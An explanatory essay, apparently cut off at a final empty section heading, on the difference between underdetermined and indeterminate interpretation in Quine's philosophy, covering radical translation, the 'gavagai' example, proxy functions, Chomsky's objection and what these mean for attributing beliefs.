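# Indeterminacy and underdetermination in interpreting behaviour, and what they mean for attributing beliefs

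## What is the difference between underdetermined and indeterminate interpretation?

In the philosophy of mind and language, interpretation means assigning meanings to an agent's words and assigning beliefs and desires to the agent. People interpret others on the basis of what they say and do. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1908–2000) argued that this basis may not be enough, because two conflicting interpretations of a speaker can both fit everything the speaker would ever say or do. Interpretation is underdetermined if one of the two is right but the behaviour does not show which, and indeterminate if nothing makes one right rather than the other.

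Suppose Ana carries an umbrella to work every morning. One observer thinks she considers rain likely and would slightly prefer to stay dry. Another thinks she considers rain unlikely but hates getting wet. Both accounts fit every morning so far, because a belief does not produce behaviour by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) also uses the example of an umbrella, which someone who expects rain will take only if she also thinks it keeps the rain off and does not want to get wet. So a weaker belief combined with a stronger desire can lead to the same action.

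In ordinary life the observers would look for more evidence. They could ask Ana about the weather, or offer her a small bet on it, and her response would probably count against one of the accounts. They simply had too little evidence to choose between them. Philosophers of science call this transient underdetermination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, they can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle it. Sometimes the deciding observation can't be made yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares the claim that all doughnuts are delicious with the claim that they are delicious until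 2028 and inedible afterwards. Every doughnut so far supports both claims, and the first one of 2028 will decide between them.

Now suppose that everything Ana would do in any circumstances, including her answers and bets, fits both accounts equally well. One account might still be right, for example because her brain stores a low estimate of the chance of rain. (A brain scan is also an observation, so "observation" here means observation of what she does.) But perhaps nothing about Ana, down to the last nerve cell, favours one account over the other. In that case, there is no fact about which account is right.

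### The test for a fact of the matter

The philosopher A. W. Moore, in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, states the difference exactly. It arises for two accounts of some matter that meet three conditions:

1. The accounts are incompatible: some sentence, with its interpretation held fixed, is true according to one and false according to the other.
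2. They are empirically equivalent: they are compatible with exactly the same possible evidence.
3. One of them is true.

Moore's test, which concerns the third condition, is whether there is a fact (a "fact of the matter") that makes one account true and the other false. If there is, the choice between the accounts is merely underdetermined, and if there isn't, it is indeterminate. When contrasted with "indeterminate", the word "underdetermined" alone also implies that a fact exists but the evidence does not establish it. Ana's case as it stood at the start does not meet the conditions, because a bet could have separated the two accounts.

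Moore can require that one account be true while allowing that no fact makes it so, because he uses a very thin notion of truth. Calling an account true in this sense amounts to asserting it, and people can assert an account that they have simply chosen. In his example, it is true that electrons have negative charge and positrons positive charge, but no fact determines that it should be so rather than the reverse. Readers who dislike truth without facts can replace "true" with "acceptable" in the third condition, and the test still works.

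The phrase "no fact of the matter" applies to the choice between two accounts, not to every sentence in them. Whether the word "rabbit" denotes rabbits depends on facts about English speakers, and an account on which it denotes helicopters gets those facts wrong, as Moore notes. Indeterminacy therefore means that the facts rule out a great many interpretations but leave more than one.

Moore follows Quine in taking all facts to be physical facts, that is, facts about how the fundamental states recognised by physics are distributed. Physics here means whatever science identifies the states whose redistribution makes up every event, so it would have to deal with immaterial souls if there were any. The view requires only that every real difference come with a physical one, and nobody needs to be able to restate "Ana expects rain" in terms of particles. Quine writes, in a line quoted in the Stanford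 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, that nothing happens, "not the flicker of a thought, without some redistribution of microphysical states".

Two accounts are physically equivalent if they are compatible with exactly the same distributions of fundamental physical states. Let E(A) stand for the possible bodies of evidence that are compatible with an account A, and P(A) for the physical distributions that are compatible with it. Then:

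- A and B are empirically equivalent if E(A) = E(B).
- A and B are physically equivalent if P(A) = P(B).

Gathering evidence is a physical process, so physically equivalent accounts are also empirically equivalent. The reverse need not hold. If E(A) = E(B) but P(A) ≠ P(B), the accounts describe different worlds that would look the same, which leaves room for underdetermination. Indeterminacy requires the stronger condition that P(A) = P(B) even though A and B contradict each other.

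An observer cannot tell these two situations apart by collecting evidence. Whatever comes in will fit both accounts, because they are empirically equivalent in either case. So the claim that no evidence could ever favour one interpretation over another does not by itself show that interpretation is indeterminate. It has to be combined with a claim about the facts. (Quine had separate reasons for thinking that translation, unlike physics, meets this further condition.)

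Cosmology offers an example of underdetermination. The philosopher of science John Earman pointed out that general relativity allows universes with different global shapes that no observer inside them could tell apart, even an idealised one who lived for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the evidence needed to distinguish them never reaches anyone. Concluding from this that the universe has no particular shape would take much more argument.

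In *Underdetermination versus Indeterminacy*, Lara Peñaranda (2009) argues that underdetermination is enough for indeterminacy in any area, including physics. This seems to require the premise that possible evidence could settle every fact. Anyone who accepts that premise for beliefs but not for the shape of the universe has to explain the difference. Lara Peñaranda is at least consistent in treating both alike.

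In other cases, it is unclear whether a question is underdetermined or indeterminate. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or drifts at a constant velocity. Newton believed that it was at rest, so for him there was a fact that observation could not reveal. A common reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is that absolute velocity was never a legitimate part of the theory and should be cut from it. On that view, there is no fact about whether the universe is at rest or drifting.

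Moore observes that people use simplicity, elegance and usefulness to choose between accounts in both underdetermined and indeterminate cases. The choice can be mistaken only if there is a fact about which account is correct. Otherwise, people who chose differently have not made an error, and the most one can say is that they mean something different by their words. Underdetermined accounts can also differ in credibility. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that one of two empirically equivalent theories may have better support, for example because it follows from a more general theory with its own evidence. If this is right, an interpreter can sometimes have good reason to prefer one account of Ana even when her behaviour fits both.

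### Rival accounts and rival notations

One thermometer shows 20 °C and another shows 68 °F. The readings do not conflict under Moore's first condition, because no sentence is true according to one and false according to the other if the meanings of "Celsius" and "Fahrenheit" stay fixed. They give one account in two notations, so there are no rivals for a fact to decide between.

Quine wanted to keep merely verbal differences between theories out of the discussion of underdetermination. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anybody can produce a "rival" to a physical theory by respelling one of its terms throughout, but the result is of no interest. Quine therefore proposed a test, quoted by Lara Peñaranda, on which two formulations express the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and some reinterpretation of the predicates in one makes it logically equivalent to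 the other. If some people accepted all the sentences that physicists accept, but with the words "molecule" and "electron" exchanged, the sensible conclusion would be that they use each word to mean what physicists mean by the other.

By this test the electron example also looks rather like a case of notation, because swapping "positive" and "negative" throughout makes the two accounts of charge coincide. Moore can still treat it as a case of indeterminacy because he keeps the words of the language as they are, so "Electrons have negative charge" is true on one account and false on the other. Whether two accounts are genuine rivals can therefore depend on how much reinterpretation one allows. This question is open for beliefs. "Ana considers rain likely" and "Ana considers rain unlikely" conflict in ordinary English, but the philosopher Donald Davidson compared some differences between interpretations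 to differences between temperature scales.

The following table gives an example of each situation. The mental example in the middle row assumes that observation is limited to behaviour.

| Situation | Non-mental example | Mental example |
|---|---|---|
| More observation would decide | Does light travel faster in water or in air? | Does Ana consider rain likely, or does she consider it unlikely and hate getting wet? |
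| No possible observation would decide, but a fact does | Which of two global shapes does spacetime have, if no observer could receive the distinguishing evidence? | Does a citizen who would never reveal dissent in any circumstances secretly think a government's purges wrong? |
| No fact decides | Is it electrons or positrons that have the negative charge? | Does a person who professes the essential nobility of man believe in it, or only pay lip service to it? |

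The last mental example comes from Quine himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought there is a fact of the matter about most attributions of belief, namely a state of the person's nervous system that explains the relevant behaviour or would explain it if the occasion arose. But he also thought that for some lofty beliefs, nothing in the nervous system distinguishes believing from going along with the words. The actual physical facts then fit both descriptions of the person, so there is no fact of the matter about which is correct, even if a different state of the nervous system would have settled the question.

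### Behaviour, dispositions and all the physical facts

The secretive citizen in the table is a more extreme version of a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a Muscovite in 1937 believes that Stalin's purges are morally wrong but keeps this to himself. The citizen's case shows how much interpretation depends on which facts count. His actual behaviour, meaning everything he has said and done, may be the same as that of a loyal neighbour. If only that behaviour counts, there is no basis for choosing between calling him a dissenter and calling him a loyalist.

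His behavioural dispositions are a wider base, covering what he would say or do in every possible circumstance, including those that never arise. If the political climate changed, he would speak out and his neighbour would not, so the two men's dispositions differ. If he were so guarded that no circumstances would bring out his opinion, their dispositions would match too.

The widest base is all the physical facts, including the state of his brain, his history and his surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine holds that dispositions are themselves physical states. On this view, calling a glass fragile means that its structure would lead it to break under certain conditions. The physical facts therefore include the facts about dispositions, and they may also include differences inside the two men that would never show in anything they did.

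Whether an interpretation counts as indeterminate always depends on which facts are assumed to be the only ones that could settle it. Lara Peñaranda takes two readings of Quine's thesis about translation from a book by Thomas Bonk. On the behaviourist reading, the only basis for judging a translation is the speaker's overt behaviour. On the physicalist reading, the basis is all the physical and neurophysiological facts about the speaker's cognitive processes and environment. The same two translations could be indeterminate on the first reading and merely underdetermined on the second. So someone who says there is no fact of the matter is claiming both that the chosen facts don't settle which translation is right and that no other facts are relevant.

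The second claim is often the weaker one. If someone holds that behaviour and dispositions do not settle what a word denotes, Moore suggests asking about neurophysiology, or about the causal relations between uses of the word and the things it denotes. Lara Peñaranda replies that the same alternatives will reappear whatever kind of evidence one adds. That reply may be correct, but it needs an argument about this wider evidence, not just the fact that behaviour fits both accounts.

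Which facts are enough to settle what someone believes depends on what a belief is. Interpretivism is the view that to have a belief is to be best interpreted as having it. Its most prominent defenders, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, connect belief with patterns in observable behaviour. Both accept that several incompatible interpretations may sometimes be equally good, with no fact about which is correct.

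Representationalism is the view that having a belief means having an internal state that carries the belief's content and plays the right role, such as being available for reasoning and planning. Jerry Fodor, one of its best-known advocates, took these states to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". On this view, two people could behave alike in all possible circumstances and still believe different things, because their internal states have different contents.

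The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement between interpretivists and representationalists with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes an American tax lawyer and football fan. He is disposed to behave in every way like a normal human being, but nobody knows what is in his head. An interpretivist can already say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist may find this very likely, but would still want to know what is going on inside him.

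## How can the same behaviour fit incompatible interpretations?

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who has to learn a language unrelated to any she knows, with nobody to interpret for her. She can observe only what happens around the speakers and how they respond. Quine called her task radical translation. He admitted that real linguists never face it in this pure form, because they can usually find somebody who knows a little of both languages. But the pure case helps to separate the parts of a translation that are based on the speakers' behaviour from those the translator adds.

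### Translating whole sentences

A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". A linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess at what he said. She can't get much further just by listening. Suppose the language has one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". All three would fit a white rabbit, but the speaker will probably say only one, and she won't learn that he would have accepted the other two. So she has to say the sentences herself, in various situations, and see whether he agrees.

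First she has to find out how people express agreement. Suppose they often answer her with "Evet" or "Yok". She can repeat a speaker's statements to him, and if he usually answers "Evet", it probably means "yes". She can also try both words in reply to his remarks and see which he takes more calmly. If all her later guesses go badly, she may have swapped the two.

She can now ask "Gavagai?" in front of rabbits, white cats and empty fields. She is investigating what Quine calls the *stimulus meaning* of the sentence. Its affirmative half is the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent, and its negative half is the class of all those that would prompt him to dissent. A stimulation σ prompts assent, in Quine's sense, if there is another stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent when asked after σ′ and then assent when asked again after σ. Without this condition,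 a speaker who knew that someone was away tracking a giraffe would assent all day to a sentence saying so, and everything he saw would count towards the meaning of that sentence.

A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eye, together with whatever reaches the other senses. It is not the rabbit itself, because a convincing fake would prompt the same answer. Stimulus meaning also covers stimulations that never occur, so it describes the speaker's behavioural dispositions, and his actual answers are only a sample of these.

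The stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" won't match exactly. Quine imagines a local fly that accompanies rabbits and that speakers recognise from some way off. If they saw such a fly near a vague movement in the grass, they would say yes to "Gavagai", but the linguist wouldn't say yes to "Rabbit". Either "Gavagai" partly means something about flies, or the speakers know more about rabbits than she does. Quine thought that nothing in their behaviour separates the two descriptions once everyone in the community shares the knowledge. The linguist has to accept a close match and put the remaining differences down to interference.

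For some sentences this works well. Quine calls a sentence more observational the more closely its stimulus meanings agree across speakers. "Red" ranks very high and "Rabbit" fairly high. "Bachelor" ranks low, because the sight of a man's face prompts assent only from people who already know that he is unmarried. When the linguist translates a highly observational sentence, she makes an ordinary empirical guess from samples. At this stage her evidence underdetermines the translation, but the translation is still right or wrong, because the stimulus meanings of the two sentences either roughly coincide or don't.

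The linguist can also use assent and dissent to identify some logical words. A particle expresses negation if adding it turns every short sentence a speaker accepts into one he rejects, and vice versa. A word that joins two sentences means "and" if speakers accept the compound exactly when they accept both halves. The linguist can also pick out sentences that speakers accept whatever stimulation they receive.

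The linguist still can't translate most of the language, including nearly everything the speakers might say about their ancestors or the causes of illness. To translate the rest, she cuts the utterances she has heard into short recurring pieces, treats these as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine calls the pairings *analytical hypotheses*. They must agree with the translations she already has, and as far as possible they should match sentences that speakers accept no matter what with English sentences of the same kind. The resulting dictionary and grammar give her a translation of every sentence in the language, including those she could never check against a stimulation. According to Quine, the analytical hypotheses go beyond anything contained in the speakers' dispositions.

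### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

The linguist has good evidence for translating the sentence "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit", but this doesn't settle what the word "gavagai" applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts (such as an ear that is still on its rabbit), or to rabbit stages, which are short stretches of a rabbit's existence. Whenever a rabbit is there, so are some of its undetached parts and one of its stages, so the speaker will say "Evet" to "Gavagai?" in exactly the same circumstances on all three translations. Pointing doesn't help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a part and a stage of it.

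It seems that a linguist could find out what a word refers to by asking the speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a linguist who points to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asks in the speaker's language, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" Because the ear and foot are different parts of the rabbit, a speaker who assents by saying "Evet" would seem to be using "gavagai" for whole rabbits.

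Quine's answer is that the linguist has already translated some expression as "is the same as", and this translation is one of her analytical hypotheses. Someone who takes gavagais to be rabbit parts can translate it differently:

| "Gavagai" applies to | The expression for sameness means | What the linguist asked | Why "Evet" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbits | "is the same as" | Is this the same rabbit as that? | There is only one rabbit. |
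| undetached rabbit parts | "is part of the same rabbit as" | Is this part of the same rabbit as that? | The ear and the foot belong to one rabbit. |
| rabbit stages | "is a stage of the same rabbit as" | Is this a stage of the same rabbit as that? | Both stages belong to one rabbit. |

Counting raises the same difficulty, because the linguist has to translate the number words too. When a speaker looks at a single rabbit and says that there is "one gavagai", the phrase could mean "one rabbit" or "parts of one rabbit", even though a rabbit has many parts. Quine thought that the translations of articles, pronouns, plurals and the word for identity depend on one another, so a translator can't settle one without making decisions about the others.

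But the changes have to work everywhere an expression is used, and people presumably use the same expression for "the same" in "the same river" and "the same debt". Quine wrote that compensating changes to how other expressions are translated could "doubtless" accommodate both translations of "gavagai", but he did not work them out.

Gareth Evans argued in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that the way predicates combine narrows the choice of translations. If "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts and another word means "white", speakers ought to accept "white gavagai" for a brown rabbit with one white foot, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If they accept it only when the whole rabbit is white, anyone who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" must also retranslate the other word. If it means "part of a white thing", speakers should still accept the phrase for the brown rabbit, since a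 toe on the white foot is a rabbit part and also part of a white thing, the foot. "Part of a white rabbit" gives the right result for rabbits but doesn't fit when speakers use the same word for a white hut.

The translator may be able to avoid this problem, because Quine allowed analytical hypotheses to translate a word differently in different contexts. She could adopt the rule that, next to a noun for parts of some kind of thing, the word means "part of a white thing of that kind". This rule works for huts if she also takes "hut" to apply to parts of huts. But it makes a simple-looking adjective rather complicated, and other adjectives may need similar rules.

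Opinions differ on whether such repairs always succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jerry Fodor alongside Evans among the objectors, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard maintain that some alternative translation, however odd, will survive any test of this type. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, notes that Crispin Wright has suggested a repair for Quine's case, but complains that the literature lacks detail. Much seems to depend on what a translation is for. Complexity is no objection if the translation only has to fit what speakers would accept and reject, but a simpler account has an advantage if it must also explain how they understand new combinations of familiar words. Quine agreed that linguists would prefer to match a short word to a conspicuous whole object, but he regarded this as a practical policy, not a law about how people speak.

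### Reshuffling the objects

Rabbit parts pose a problem because each rabbit has many of them, and a predicate may be true of some and false of others. Quine's more general way of changing the reference of words avoids this by giving every object exactly one stand-in. He called the rule that assigns the stand-ins a *proxy function*. Names and predicates have to be reinterpreted together, so that each name refers to the stand-in for its old object and each predicate is true of a stand-in exactly when it used to be true of the original.

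A tiny language is enough to see how this works. Suppose there are only three objects, a dog, a cat and a rabbit, and that their names are "Rex", "Tib" and "Hazel". The dog and the rabbit are brown, and only the rabbit is asleep. Let the proxy function *f* be a permutation, which means that it reshuffles the objects without merging any or leaving any out:

- *f*(dog) = cat
- *f*(cat) = rabbit
- *f*(rabbit) = dog

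On the new interpretation, "Rex" refers to the cat, "Tib" to the rabbit and "Hazel" to the dog. "Is brown" used to be true of the dog and the rabbit, so it is now true of their stand-ins, the cat and the dog. "Is asleep" used to be true of the rabbit alone and is now true of the dog alone. The language has six simple sentences:

| Sentence | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
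| Rex is brown | dog in {dog, rabbit}: true | cat in {cat, dog}: true |
| Tib is brown | cat in {dog, rabbit}: false | rabbit in {cat, dog}: false |
| Hazel is brown | rabbit in {dog, rabbit}: true | dog in {cat, dog}: true |
| Rex is asleep | dog in {rabbit}: false | cat in {dog}: false |
| Tib is asleep | cat in {rabbit}: false | rabbit in {dog}: false |
| Hazel is asleep | rabbit in {rabbit}: true | dog in {dog}: true |

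Every sentence keeps its truth value. In general, if *a* is an object, *f*(*a*) is its stand-in, *F* is the set of things a predicate is true of, and *f*(*F*) is the set of their stand-ins, then *f*(*a*) is in *f*(*F*) exactly when *a* is in *F*.

Longer sentences also keep their truth values. "Not", "and" and "or" form sentences whose truth values depend only on those of their parts. "Something is brown and asleep" is true on the usual interpretation because of the rabbit, and on the new one because of the dog. "Everything is brown" is false on both, since each leaves one object out of the set that "brown" applies to. The word for identity can keep its ordinary meaning, because *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) are the same object exactly when *a* and *b* are. Sentences with a predicate for a relation, such as "is chasing", also keep their truth values if the predicate now applies to two stand-ins exactly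 when it used to apply to the originals.

Evans's test cannot rule out this construction. The test relied on "white" and "gavagai" both being able to apply to a rabbit's foot when the rabbit as a whole was not white. Under a permutation, two predicates both apply to a stand-in exactly when they both applied to the original object.

So far the example covers only one moment. If the rabbit wakes up, "Hazel is asleep" becomes false on the usual interpretation, so it must become false on the new one too. On the new interpretation, "is asleep" therefore has to mean something like "is the stand-in for a sleeping thing", because a fixed label for the set {dog} would still apply to the dog after the rabbit woke. On this reading, the dog satisfies the predicate exactly when the rabbit is asleep, even if the dog itself is running around the garden. If every predicate is defined in this way, the two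 interpretations make the same sentences true in every possible situation.

This is why no pattern of assent can reveal the change. Anything that would lead a speaker to accept "Hazel is asleep" fits both interpretations. If someone asks her whether "Hazel" is the name of a rabbit or a dog, she will say "a rabbit", but on the new interpretation "rabbit" is true of the dog that stands in for the rabbit, so her answer is still correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a speaker's own explanations can be reinterpreted in the same way as the words she is explaining.

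A real language refers to too many objects for anyone to list their stand-ins one by one. Quine suggested a uniform rule that replaces each physical object with its complement, which is everything in space and time except that object. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a handout for a metaphysics course, applies the rule to "Harry is tall". "Harry" now refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" is true of the complements of tall things, so the sentence is still true.

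The two interpretations of the small language conflict, because "Hazel" refers to a rabbit on one and to a dog on the other. If there is no fact about which is right, the same will be true of ordinary names. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, discusses arguments that nothing settles whether "London" refers to the city in the south of England or to Sydney. He notes that many people find this conclusion crazy, and asks what would go wrong for someone who accepted it.

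An obvious objection is that people say "Hazel" because of their dealings with a rabbit, and the dog has nothing to do with it. The permutation argument proves only that the truth values of sentences, in all possible circumstances, don't determine what words refer to, so it doesn't answer this objection or Moore's question about causal relations. Quine restricted the relevant facts from the start, writing in the preface to *Word and Object* that there is no justification for comparing meanings except in terms of people's dispositions to respond openly to stimulations that others can observe too. Readers who reject this restriction can accept every line of the table and still think that "Hazel" refers to the rabbit.

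### The stronger thesis about whole sentences

Choosing between the translations "There's a rabbit" and "There are undetached rabbit parts" doesn't change what a speaker is saying about the world in any way that matters to a listener, because both are appropriate in the same situations. Quine also held a stronger view, the indeterminacy of sentence translation, on which equally correct translations can differ in what whole sentences say. He claims in *Word and Object* that two translators could write complete manuals for the same language, each compatible with everything its speakers are disposed to say, whose translations are not even loosely equivalent. Some of these translations might even have opposite truth values, as long as no stimulation would encourage speakers to accept either.

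Quine argued that even a bilingual person can't settle which manual is right. She has her own way of matching sentences in the two languages, which may well be stored somewhere in her nerves, but a second bilingual could match them differently and still speak each language exactly as she does. The two would disagree only when somebody asked them to translate.

In 1960 Quine did not clearly separate this thesis from the indeterminacy of reference, but he later treated them differently. By 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was saying that there is a "trivial proof" of the indeterminacy of reference and calling the stronger thesis a "conjecture". Nothing like the permutation argument is available for the stronger thesis. If a name is reinterpreted as referring to a dog instead of a rabbit, a matching change in the predicates restores the meaning of the sentence.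 But when the meaning of the whole sentence changes, other sentences have to be reinterpreted to compensate, and nobody has a general method for doing that.

The "gavagai" case gives only limited support to the stronger thesis, which Quine also argued for from the underdetermination of physical theory. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, quotes Quine's later remark that one could imagine "with some plausibility" that some long sentences containing "gavagai" would have materially different English translations, depending on how one translated the word. Bostrom objects that this is the whole argument, and that being able to imagine such sentences does not show that any exist.

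A convincing example would be hard to produce even if the thesis were true. It would involve the whole language, because a change in how one sentence is translated has to be offset in others. A second team would have to translate the language from scratch without looking at the first team's manual. Bostrom gives another reason why rival manuals might go unnoticed. A language as small as a toddler's, with a few sentences about visible things, leaves no room for compensating changes, so only one translation works. A second might become possible as the vocabulary grows, but translators who already have one that works will extend it and never find out whether they would have reached a different one from another starting point.

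The ready-made examples that philosophers have proposed are not very persuasive. In one version of projective geometry, swapping the words "point" and "plane" throughout the axioms keeps them all true. This works because the axioms alone don't determine what the words mean, so it doesn't show that someone looking at a dot could correctly be described as talking about a plane. Henri Poincaré described two theories of space that make the same predictions. In one, space is infinite, and in the other, it is finite and bodies shrink as they approach its edge. Matching predictions are not enough to let a translator choose freely which theory to attribute to a speaker. Bostrom points out that the translation would also have to fit the use of words for size and distance in conversations about tables and journeys.

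According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a translation has to preserve more than the links between sentences and stimulations. People who accept one sentence are often more likely to accept certain others, and a good translation should preserve these links between sentences too. This added requirement might still allow two translation manuals, or it might rule out every serious rival to one of them.

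Robert Kirk tried to prove that behaviour fits only one interpretation. He imagined two children, Emma and Marcia, who are alike except that Emma is learning English and Marcia is learning a version of English in which every meaningful unit is reversed, so that "bird" becomes "drib". At the start, each has about 200 basic expressions, which are so closely connected with visible things that only the obvious translation fits. The children then learn the rest in very small steps. Kirk argued that at each step they could explain the new word using vocabulary that already has a determinate translation, so no rival translation ever becomes possible.

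Bostrom was not convinced, because Quine denied that theoretical words can be defined using observation sentences, and without such definitions a little freedom might enter the translation along the way. Even if one translation works at every step, a translation begun from another part of the language might work too. Still, Bostrom suspected that there is probably not much indeterminacy. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since neither side has a proof and the examples of indeterminacy keep failing.

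### What each thesis would mean for belief

According to Quine, a statement such as "Ana believes that it will rain" relates Ana to a sentence in the language of the person making the statement. The beliefs that person can correctly attribute to Ana therefore depend on how they translate the sentences she accepts.

A proxy function makes little difference here. It may turn her word for the street into a word for everything except the street, but the change in her predicates cancels this out. She is still right or wrong about the weather in the same circumstances, and she has the same reason to take her umbrella. Indeterminate reference threatens only beliefs that consist in thinking something of a particular object. Believing of Hazel that she is asleep is one such belief, if it requires a definite relation to one rabbit. Quine accepted this category of belief in the 1950s but gave it up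 in the late 1960s, because he could find no clear standard for when such an attribution is correct.

The stronger thesis would also affect ordinary beliefs. Quine imagines a linguist who translates a sentence as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". The whole community accepts the sentence so firmly that no stimulation would shake it. He thinks the linguist should be suspicious of this translation and keep it only if avoiding it would make her analytical hypotheses much more complicated. Suppose a second linguist accepts the complications and translates the sentence as a platitude about rabbits. If both translation manuals fit everything the speakers would ever say, and no other fact about the speakers favours either, then there is no fact of the matter about whether the speakers believe in reincarnation.

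## Why would interpretation be worse off than physics?

In 1969 the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had found no problem peculiar to translation, since every scientific theory goes beyond the evidence for it. Physicists could perhaps account for all their observations in more than one way, but nobody concludes that there is no fact of the matter about electrons. If two translation manuals fit everything the speakers would ever say, a linguist may be unable to find out which is right, but Chomsky saw no reason to conclude that neither is. He complained that Quine lets physicists hold a tentative theory but "for some reason" forbids linguists to do the same.

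So Chomsky can accept that behaviour underdetermines translation. What he wants to know is how Quine gets from there to indeterminacy.

### Quine's reply to Chomsky

Quine (1968), in *Replies*, agreed with much of this. He accepted that all possible observations of speech are compatible with several conflicting translation manuals, just as all possible observations of nature are compatible with several conflicting physical theories. A linguist answers questions from the manual she has, as a physicist does from the theory she holds.

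According to Quine, the difference appears once people have settled on a physical theory. He called theory in physics an "ultimate parameter", meaning that there is no more basic standpoint from which anyone could overrule it, since people always talk about the facts from within some theory of the world. The theory they adopt settles the questions of physics, including what the particles in a speaker's nerves are doing. Quine thought a linguist who had all of this information would still have several translation manuals to choose from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that the indeterminacy of translation withstands even "the whole truth about nature".

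His reply amounts to the following argument:

1. Several conflicting manuals fit all the speakers' speech dispositions.
2. Speech dispositions are the only facts that bear on whether a manual is correct.
3. So the manuals are physically equivalent.
4. So there is no fact of the matter about which manual is correct.

The premises do not establish that the two manuals are physically equivalent. They concern only the dispositions that speakers actually have, whereas physically equivalent manuals must also fit equally well under distributions of physical states that never occur. Suppose one linguist translates a sentence as "All rabbits are men reincarnate" and another translates it as a platitude about rabbits. Both translations may fit speakers who accept the sentence whatever happens. But if the speakers had tended to doubt it whenever somebody questioned life after death, the translation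 about reincarnation would have fitted much better. Some possible physical states therefore favour one manual over the other.

Quine can repair the argument by claiming less. It is enough for indeterminacy that the actual physical facts fit both manuals, as they fitted both descriptions of the person who professes the nobility of man. The conclusion then follows from the two premises.

Indeterminacy covers beliefs as well as sentences. Quine originally said that the two translators could agree in everything they were disposed to say, except when translating. Robert Kirk pointed out that they would also disagree, in English, about what the speaker had said or believed. One would report that he believes in reincarnation, and the other would deny that he does. Quine accepted the correction. He also agreed with the philosopher Gilbert Harman that people can report a foreigner's beliefs only relative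 to some scheme of translation.

### Why only dispositions would count

Quine's argument depends on the premise that only speech dispositions bear on whether a translation is correct. Without it, he could claim only that behaviour fits several translation manuals, which Chomsky could accept. Physicalism can't replace that premise, because brain states and causal histories are also physical, so physicalism doesn't exclude them. *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003) also concludes that Quine's decisive arguments come from his behaviourism, not his physicalism.

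Quine said much the same. Grigoriev reports in *Meaning as Hypothesis* that Quine held that behaviourism, not physicalism, was crucial, and that his thesis would survive even "the rankest mentalistic ontology". Even to someone who believed in immaterial minds full of ideas, Quine would still say that these ideas don't make any one translation the correct one.

Quine's reason concerns how people learn to speak. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1992), he describes children as starting with observation sentences such as "Mama" and "Milk". A child connects each sentence with what she sees or feels at the time, and she can learn it from other people only on occasions they share. When she tries out "rabbit", the adults can judge whether she has got it right only from her behaviour and the visible surroundings.

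Suppose two children would always say the same things in the same circumstances, but differ in some hidden way. No adult could have corrected one and not the other. The community therefore did not teach them this difference and could not require it of a competent speaker. Quine concluded that words mean no more than people can gather from "overt behavior in observable circumstances" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

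This is a good argument about what a community can teach, but children may acquire more than they are taught. Chomsky held that they bring innate structure to learning a language. If all human brains divide a scene into whole animals rather than their parts, all children may settle on the same meaning for "rabbit" even though the evidence doesn't rule out other meanings. Quine could answer that this is a fact about speakers' psychology, not about the public meaning of their words.

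That answer is less convincing for beliefs. Speakers share their words, so a word's meaning plausibly can't depend on something no other speaker could check. But Ana can expect rain without anyone having taught her to, and infants presumably expect things before they can talk. A person could consistently accept that dispositions settle what words mean but deny that they settle what people believe.

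Yoes also describes critics who complain that Quine holds meanings to a standard he doesn't apply elsewhere. They ask why "meaning" shouldn't be a theoretical term, like those of physics, justified by its usefulness in a theory of language. They find Quine's standard especially odd because he had argued against reducing the statements of science to experience one at a time. They add that indeterminacy is hardly surprising if one assumes behaviourism at the start.

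On Grigoriev's reading, Quine would have allowed talk of meanings, at least as shorthand for some poorly understood mechanism, if someone had shown that a difference in meaning always goes with an independently verifiable difference elsewhere. Physicists posit electrons because electrons explain things, but if both manuals account equally well for what the speakers say, the claim that one gives the real meanings explains nothing further about their speech. It might still explain something else, such as how they reason silently, and in that case the critics would have a point.

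Grigoriev prefers to defend Quine with a theory of meaning that combines ideas from the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the physicist Pierre Duhem. Peirce held that the meaning of a sentence depends on what would count as evidence for it. Duhem held that most theoretical sentences have evidence only as parts of a larger body of theory. Grigoriev's example is "Summers here are rainy". Whether rain on seven days out of thirty supports it depends on what else one accepts, such as how much rain falls in the rest of the year. Such a sentence has no evidence of its own, so on Peirce's account it has no separate meaning for a translator to match. Quine thought indeterminacy was the "natural conclusion" for theoretical sentences. But the argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that a sentence can mean more than the evidence for it.

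### Translating a foreigner's physics

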